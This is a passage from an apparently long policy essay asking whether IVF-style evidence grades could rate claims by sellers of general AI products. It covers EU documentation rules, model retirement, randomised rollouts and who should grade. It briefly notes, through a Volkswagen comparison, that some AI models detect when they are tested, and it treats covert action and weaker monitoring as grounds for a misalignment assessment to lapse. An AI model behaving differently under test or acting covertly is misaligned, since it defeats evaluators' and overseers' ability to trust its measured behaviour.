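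No court has ruled on these allegations. The suits will depend partly on what OpenAI told the public. If it said that a particular protection worked, the states can test that statement, and they might use evidence like the Youth AI Safety Institute's results, published a week before the suits. A general impression of safety is harder to prove false, because more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week and even terrible individual cases don't show how common the harm is.

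OpenAI's reply has a similar weakness. "Industry-leading" compares its protections with those of other companies, so it could be true even if every company's protections were poor. A court could learn much more from internal records of how often the protections failed and what OpenAI knew when it advertised them. Unlike the public ratings, a lawsuit can force a company to hand over such records. But the answer may come years after customers needed it, and a settlement could keep the records private.

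### What the EU makes companies write down

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep a technical file, whether or not anyone sues. The file must cover how the provider trained and tested the model and what the tests found. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, test whether their models can be made to misbehave, and report serious incidents.

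| Document | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Technical file with test results | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information on what the model can and can't do | Companies that build the model into their own products |
| Summary of the training material | Everyone |

Ordinary customers therefore see only the last of these, which describes what went into the model and does not help them judge whether it works. A company that builds a tutoring app on the model should receive more, including a description of the model's limits, but it does not have to pass this on to schools or parents. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models are among the most powerful.

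A voluntary code of practice goes slightly further. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to publish a summary of their risk reports if this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, but they may leave out commercially sensitive details. The companies decide much of what the public sees, as Anthropic did when it withheld evidence that METR had found informative.

The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are more useful to buyers. They require the provider to supply instructions that state how accurate the system is and when it may fail. But a general chatbot isn't automatically high-risk, so the most widely used products may never come with such instructions.

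The EU already requires companies to document much of what an evidence grader would want to see. The AI Office could ask for the test results behind an advertised claim, but the AI Act does not require it to check the claim against them or to publish a verdict for customers.

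## Whether the IVF grading scheme would work for general AI products

Public evidence grades could discipline the sellers of general AI products if five premises held:

1. A grader can pin a claim to an outcome, a population and a comparator.
2. An independent grader can get the evidence.
3. The evidence stays valid long enough to be useful.
4. Buyers see the grade and use it.
5. A poor grade costs the seller something.

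For IVF add-ons, the first three hold fairly well, but the last two hold only weakly, since clinics still charge for embryo ranking despite its black rating. The first three hold less well for general AI products, especially the third.

### Proposals for grading AI evidence

Researchers have proposed related schemes, but none of the three below publicly grades each claim in a seller's advertising. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates 40 capabilities of one released version of an AI agent, such as whether it stops instead of running without limit. It separately records the strength of the evidence, from the maker's documentation up to independent testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which show how deeply an auditor examined a company, not how well the company did. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted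 Research* (2026) matches the wording of scientific claims to the strength of their evidence. If the evidence is weak, a researcher may write only that AI proposed a possible mechanism.

Naik and colleagues, most of whom work for an Indian AI company, tried their scheme on 30 public agents, using language models to assign levels. The models could not determine a level for 12 because they did not have the necessary files. When the models graded the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but when the selection of evidence changed, only 11 of 22 did. SCAAC's ten-year limit on studies similarly affected its rating of testosterone. A grader of AI claims would therefore need to publish its list of studies, as the HFEA does, so that sellers and critics could point out what was missing.

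### Making a claim specific enough to grade

A grader only has to rate what the seller claims a general AI product does, since nobody could rate all of its thousands of uses. If the seller advertises faster coding and better medical answers, the product needs two ratings, just as PGT-A has separate ratings for births and miscarriages.

A more serious worry is that sellers would make vaguer claims. Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessors seldom verify companies' safety claims, partly because few of the claims are specific enough. A grader could list such claims as "too vague to test" and offer the seller a testable wording. For example, OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra does many everyday tasks "faster than you can" could become a claim that Astra completes a stated set of tasks faster than experienced office workers, including the time someone spends checking its work. If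 OpenAI declined the new wording, customers would have reason to give the original claim less weight.

### Getting hold of the evidence

Anyone can test most capability claims without the seller's help, by buying the product and recruiting users. Safety claims are harder to test, because much of the evidence is internal tests, incident records and monitoring data. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could examine this evidence on company premises or on monitored devices to keep it from competitors, much as a buyer's advisers inspect confidential files before a takeover.

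If a company still refused access, the HFEA's grey would be the wrong mark, because a company that hides its results would get the same mark as one whose product nobody has studied. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) deals with this by reserving the lowest of its four ratings for systems that the assessor didn't have enough access to evaluate. Companies would then have a reason to give access, if buyers cared about the rating.

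### Three claims in the HFEA's colours

The colours in this table are illustrative, and no grader has issued them.

| Claim, in testable form | Evidence | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants of early 2025 save experienced developers time on their own projects, compared with no AI | One randomised trial, which found a slowdown | Red, or grey if the grader has less confidence in the trial |
| Chatbots help the public choose the right level of care, compared with what people normally use at home | One randomised trial, which found no clear difference | Grey |
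| The risk from misalignment in Anthropic's models of July 2026 is low | The company's risk report and an outside review | None fits |

The HFEA gives a red rating to treatments that may make things worse. METR's first trial could justify that rating, since developers took 19% longer with AI. But the trial had only 16 developers, and its confidence interval implies a *P* value of about 0.03. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which this result does not meet, so a cautious grader could choose grey. Tools from late 2025 should be rated grey, because METR itself considers its second set of estimates unreliable.

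A product's grade can depend on which users are grouped together. A grader who treated all programmers as one group would find that METR's result conflicts with the time savings in the GitHub Copilot trial, and would give a yellow rating. Rating each group separately, as the HFEA began doing in 2023, would avoid this.

An AI grader should not rate the medical chatbots black. People did about equally well with and without them, but the trial could have missed a useful benefit. To narrow its confidence interval from about 6 percentage points either way to 3, researchers would need about 2,100 responses in each group instead of 600. SCAAC gave DHEA a black rating on similarly inconclusive evidence, and AI graders should not repeat that decision. The same chatbots should get a red rating on how well they help people name their condition, because the control group did better.

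The colours do not suit the claim about misalignment because nobody can run a randomised trial that counts catastrophes. Every such claim would be rated grey, whether the company had undergone months of outside scrutiny or published nothing. If the grader applied the HFEA's rule that potential safety concerns mean a red rating, every leading model might be red. Neither result would help anyone compare companies or notice that one had improved.

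This kind of claim needs a mark that keeps the conclusion separate from the quality of the argument for it. For Anthropic's report of August 2026, such a mark might look like this:

| Part of the mark | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reviewer's own view | METR's best guess is that the risk is low |
| Strength of the company's case | Far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence |
| What the reviewer could see | The internal version of the report, in a fairly light review |
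| What it covers | Models as they stood on 15 July 2026 |
| When it lapses | If models become better at acting covertly, or if monitoring gets weaker |

This review would probably count as limited assurance, the lowest level on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, because METR relied heavily on what Anthropic told it. The last line of the table is the most useful for the public because it lists what would change the conclusion.

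Graders can apply the colours to other safety claims. For example, the claim that a model gives novices no meaningful help in a laboratory would be grey, because the 2025 trial was inconclusive.

### How long a result stays current

The iDAScore trial shows how a good study can be overtaken by newer versions of the product it tests. Illingworth and colleagues recruited patients from January 2020 to September 2022, used version 1.2 of the software throughout, and published in August 2024. By then, Vitrolife's *iDAScore Science publications and selected abstracts* (2023) already listed a paper describing version 2, which can also score younger embryos. Chang names version 2 as the product for clinics in 2026, so the only randomised evidence on iDAScore is about an older version.

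General AI models are retired much sooner. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, collected release and retirement dates for the 50 models that medical researchers used most.

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| iDAScore trial, recruitment | 32 months |
| iDAScore trial, first patient to publication | 55 months |
| HFEA's longest interval between reviews of a rating | 60 months |
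| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, release to retirement in October 2025 | 16 months |
| GPT-5, release to planned retirement in December 2026 | 16 months |

Both models could have been released and retired, one after the other, while the iDAScore trial was still recruiting. A third of the medical papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic had retired it. Across the models with known retirement dates, the median paper appeared 538 days before its model was retired, but long-lived older models such as GPT-4 raise that figure.

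A model stays available well after a newer one is released. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had released Fable 5.2 by November, but it has said it will not retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027. A company that builds software on Fable 5.1 could therefore use that model's grade for about a year. A chatbot user who gets whichever model is current might find the same grade out of date within weeks.

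Researchers seldom repeat their tests on newer AI models. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 studies and found that the newest model in each was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints. Only three studies had clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor model. Iacono chose the studies by hand to cover a wide range of topics, so the figures may not hold for the whole field.

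### Which findings survive an update

Some conclusions about an AI product still hold after its model is replaced. Iacono proposes sorting claims by how quickly they go out of date. Rankings and accuracy scores may change with the next release, while findings about trust or how people work with AI often last longer. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) makes a similar distinction for schools, where a tutor's underlying model may change often but its way of giving feedback may stay much the same. The medical chatbot trial produced some of these longer-lasting findings, about what people tell a chatbot and what they do with its advice.

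*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) offers more direct evidence. In September 2025, Facchini asked four language models whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, two of the models had been retired and a third was no longer on the platform used for the study. The fourth, GPT-4.1, still favoured founders from elite universities, but only about four-fifths as strongly. All 16 test runs, covering models from five providers over 13 months, showed this preference. A grader could safely have said that such models favour founders from elite universities, but any published figure for the size of the bias would have gone out of date.

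The bias also changed form between DeepSeek's models. The older model mainly gave elite founders more money, while its successor mainly funded them more often. A grader who checked only the amounts would have reported that the gap among funded founders shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000, and missed that the gap in funding rates grew from 7 to 33 percentage points.

However, a change in results does not always mean that the company altered its model. One of OpenAI's newer models showed half as much bias in October as in September, but its bias had varied almost as much within a single run. Facchini repeated each test only once, so could not measure this ordinary variation. Graders should run the same test several times on the same day before they conclude that a product has changed.

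### Expiry dates and retesting

The simplest remedy is to give every grade an expiry date. New York City has a similar rule for hiring software, which lets employers rely on a bias audit for up to a year. But a year is too long for a model that its maker replaces after two months, and needlessly short for one that doesn't change.

Facchini prefers to tie new reviews to changes in the product, as do Brundage and colleagues. That depends on sellers announcing the changes, which they do unreliably. Facchini found that OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months' notice before withdrawing a model but gave three in the cases studied. In October 2026 Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with version 3.8, and disclosed this in a list of changes on its website. Facchini wants every response to identify the version that produced it, which would take little effort and would let a grader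 see when its evidence was out of date.

A rule that resets the grade after each update would also let a seller escape a red rating by releasing a new version. A green rating should turn grey when the tested version goes off sale, but a red one should stay visible, with its version number, until someone shows that the successor is better. This is somewhat unfair to sellers who have fixed the problem, though they are best placed to pay for a quick retest.

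Retests can miss a gradual decline if each version only has to be nearly as good as the last. A product updated five times a year, with each version allowed to score 2 points below the one before, could lose 10 points in a year without failing a test. Graders can prevent this by comparing every version with the same reference, such as the version that first earned the grade or people working without AI.

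For embryo ranking, much of the retesting could use old data. The embryos in both groups of the iDAScore trial grew in incubators that filmed them, so Vitrolife could run version 2 on those films. If version 2 picked either of the two embryos the trial had randomised between, the recorded outcomes would still be a fair test of its choice. Researchers would need new evidence only when it preferred a third embryo. A study on Vitrolife's list found that version 2 agreed with embryologists 63.5% of the time, close to the 65.8% for version 1.2 in the trial, so the update still leaves little room for a large benefit.

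A chatbot trial does not allow this kind of replay, because what people type next depends on what the chatbot has just told them.

### Emulated trials and randomised rollouts

Illingworth and colleagues cite work on emulating a trial from existing records as an alternative to ordinary trials of fast-changing software. Researchers write down the trial they would have liked to run, including who could join, when follow-up starts and what they would measure. They then apply those rules to the records and adjust for known differences between the groups. This avoids some common mistakes, such as counting only the people who kept using a product. The method cannot adjust for differences that nobody recorded, a limitation it shares with clinics' own studies of embryo ranking.

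AI companies sometimes create better conditions for such a study by accident. When Google redirected its customers to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the customers did not choose the date or the version, so keen users could not distort a comparison by upgrading first. A researcher could compare customers' results just before and just after the switch. The comparison could still be wrong if something else changed that week, and it would not show whether either version was better than no AI.

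A randomised rollout gives stronger evidence. The company gives the new version to a random share of its users and leaves the others on the old one for a while. Software companies routinely test new features this way, and they can find participants much faster than clinics can.

If 43% of users choose the right medical care with the old version of a chatbot, a trial would need about 26,000 people in total to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 45% with the new one. A company whose chatbot has a million conversations a day could enrol that many in 26 days if 1% of the conversations were about symptoms and a tenth of those users answered a follow-up question. Judging whether each person had made the right choice would take longer, because at five minutes per answer clinicians would need almost 2,200 hours.

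The company also controls the rollout, so it could measure how long people keep chatting instead of whether they got the right care, or publish only the results it likes. A grader should accept the results only if the company registered the outcome in advance and let outsiders analyse the data. With those conditions, rollouts are the most promising way to grade products that keep changing, at least for common uses where researchers can measure success within days or weeks.

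### Would buyers use the grade, and would sellers care?

METR's first trial showed that users can be wrong about whether an AI product helps them. Without grades, bad products could survive even though subscribers can cancel after a month, so somebody other than the user has to measure whether a product helps.

Individual subscribers would probably ignore most grades, as many IVF patients do, but employers, schools and health services are more likely to read them. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require safety audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence. A public buyer could also require evidence grades, for example by paying for a medical chatbot only if the claim it was relying on was rated green.

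A poor grade on one use would hardly affect a product with a billion users, most of whom want it for something else. But the seller could lose a contract for that use, and advertising regulators could add to the pressure by asking a company that promises a benefit why its claim is graded grey. The grade would then affect sales through a few institutions, even if most users never looked at it.

### Lessons from other labels

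Credit ratings show the danger of letting sellers pay for their own grades. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The agencies gave their top rating to thousands of securities that later lost it. Besides having this conflict of interest, the agencies underestimated how many borrowers would default at the same time. A safety case has a similar weakness when several of its safeguards could fail for the same reason.

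An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence on payment. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly placed some factories under a different system, with auditors assigned by chance, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment made several changes at once, so it does not show how much payment alone mattered, but a body grading AI products could adopt all of them.

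Sellers may improve a product to avoid a bad mark. When the United States made food companies list trans fats on labels from 2006, many changed their recipes. But companies could print zero if a serving contained less than half a gram, so a product with small servings could still contain some. AI companies would similarly work towards whatever threshold a grader set. That would be much more welcome if the threshold were based on what users achieve than if it were based on a benchmark.

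Labels also lose their meaning as products improve. So many appliances reached the top of the EU's energy scale that officials added A+, A++ and A+++, then began returning to a plain A to G scale in 2021. An evidence grade has less of this problem, because a green grade means that good studies support a claim, not that the product beats its rivals. Cheating would remain a risk. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that detected emissions tests and polluted less during them, and some AI models can also detect when someone is testing them. Graders should therefore prefer evidence from ordinary use where they can get it.

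### Who should do the grading

| Grader | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing regulator | Can demand evidence and attach rules to a grade | Slow, and few countries license general AI products |
| Public institute | Has technical staff and sells nothing | Depends on the government, and may be unable to demand evidence |
| Consumer body | Can test products without permission and explain results clearly | Sees little internal evidence, and may take donations from sellers |
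| Firm paid by sellers | Can grow quickly as demand rises | Loses business if it is too strict |

The HFEA's record suggests that a licensing regulator would be too slow. Its advisory committee asked staff in October 2022 to consider a framework for assessing AI, and the task was still unfinished in February 2024 (HFEA, 2024). In June 2022 the committee was also waiting for a new application form before it could reconsider androgen supplements, which it did not rate until February 2025. The redesign of the ratings explains part of that 32-month delay, but the delay was still twice as long as the life of GPT-5.

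A public institute seems the best choice for grading AI products. NICE has reviewed embryo selection from time-lapse films, with or without AI, although it does not license the clinics that sell it. Governments also have more technical expertise in AI than they once did. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and annual funding of £66 million, while METR has at most about 50 staff. Such an institute could not grade every product, but it could start with a few common claims about health, education and software.

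Such an institute would need a steady income that did not depend on pleasing sellers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues list several options, including an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator and payment by insurers, but do not yet recommend one. A levy based on revenue seems fairest, because every large seller would pay regardless of its grades. Private firms could still run trials under the institute's rules, but the institute would choose the firm for each trial. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI, so they have some interest in a larger market for audits, though their warning about auditors who depend on their clients goes against that interest.

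### Respectability and the cost of trials

A grade could make a weak product look respectable. A seller might advertise its chatbot as "officially rated" without giving the colour, or call grey a promising start. Care Fertility's wording about its black rating showed that a seller can make a rating sound better than it is without saying anything false. Graders could require anyone who mentions a rating to state the colour, the exact claim and the version alongside it. They should also refuse to rate a claim until the seller has advertised it, so that a company could not use ratings to publicise a product nobody had asked about.

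No rule would remove the problem completely. But sellers already make their products look respectable by citing benchmarks, customer quotations and official permission to sell. A plain grey rating next to such a claim would make it less misleading, even if a few readers found the grey encouraging.

Trials cost money, so grades could also favour large companies. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that their most basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the next level $1 million or more. Trials of capability claims can be cheaper. In its first trial, METR paid developers $150 an hour for 246 tasks, which comes to about $74,000 if each task took two hours. OpenAI could easily afford that, but it would be a serious expense for a company with five employees.

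Small companies could avoid some of this cost by making narrower claims or, if their own changes were minor, by relying on trials of the model they build on. The levy could also pay for trials of important claims by small sellers. A grader should not accept weaker evidence from a small company, because the seller's lack of money does not benefit a patient or a school.

Large companies can also afford to run many trials and publish only the best one. If a company ran 20 trials of a useless product at the usual significance threshold of 0.05, it would have about a 40% chance of at least one significant result in its favour. At the threshold of 0.005 in *Principles and Guidelines*, the chance would be about 5%. Graders should combine the stricter threshold with public registration of every trial before it starts, and treat an unpublished trial as a reason to lower the grade.
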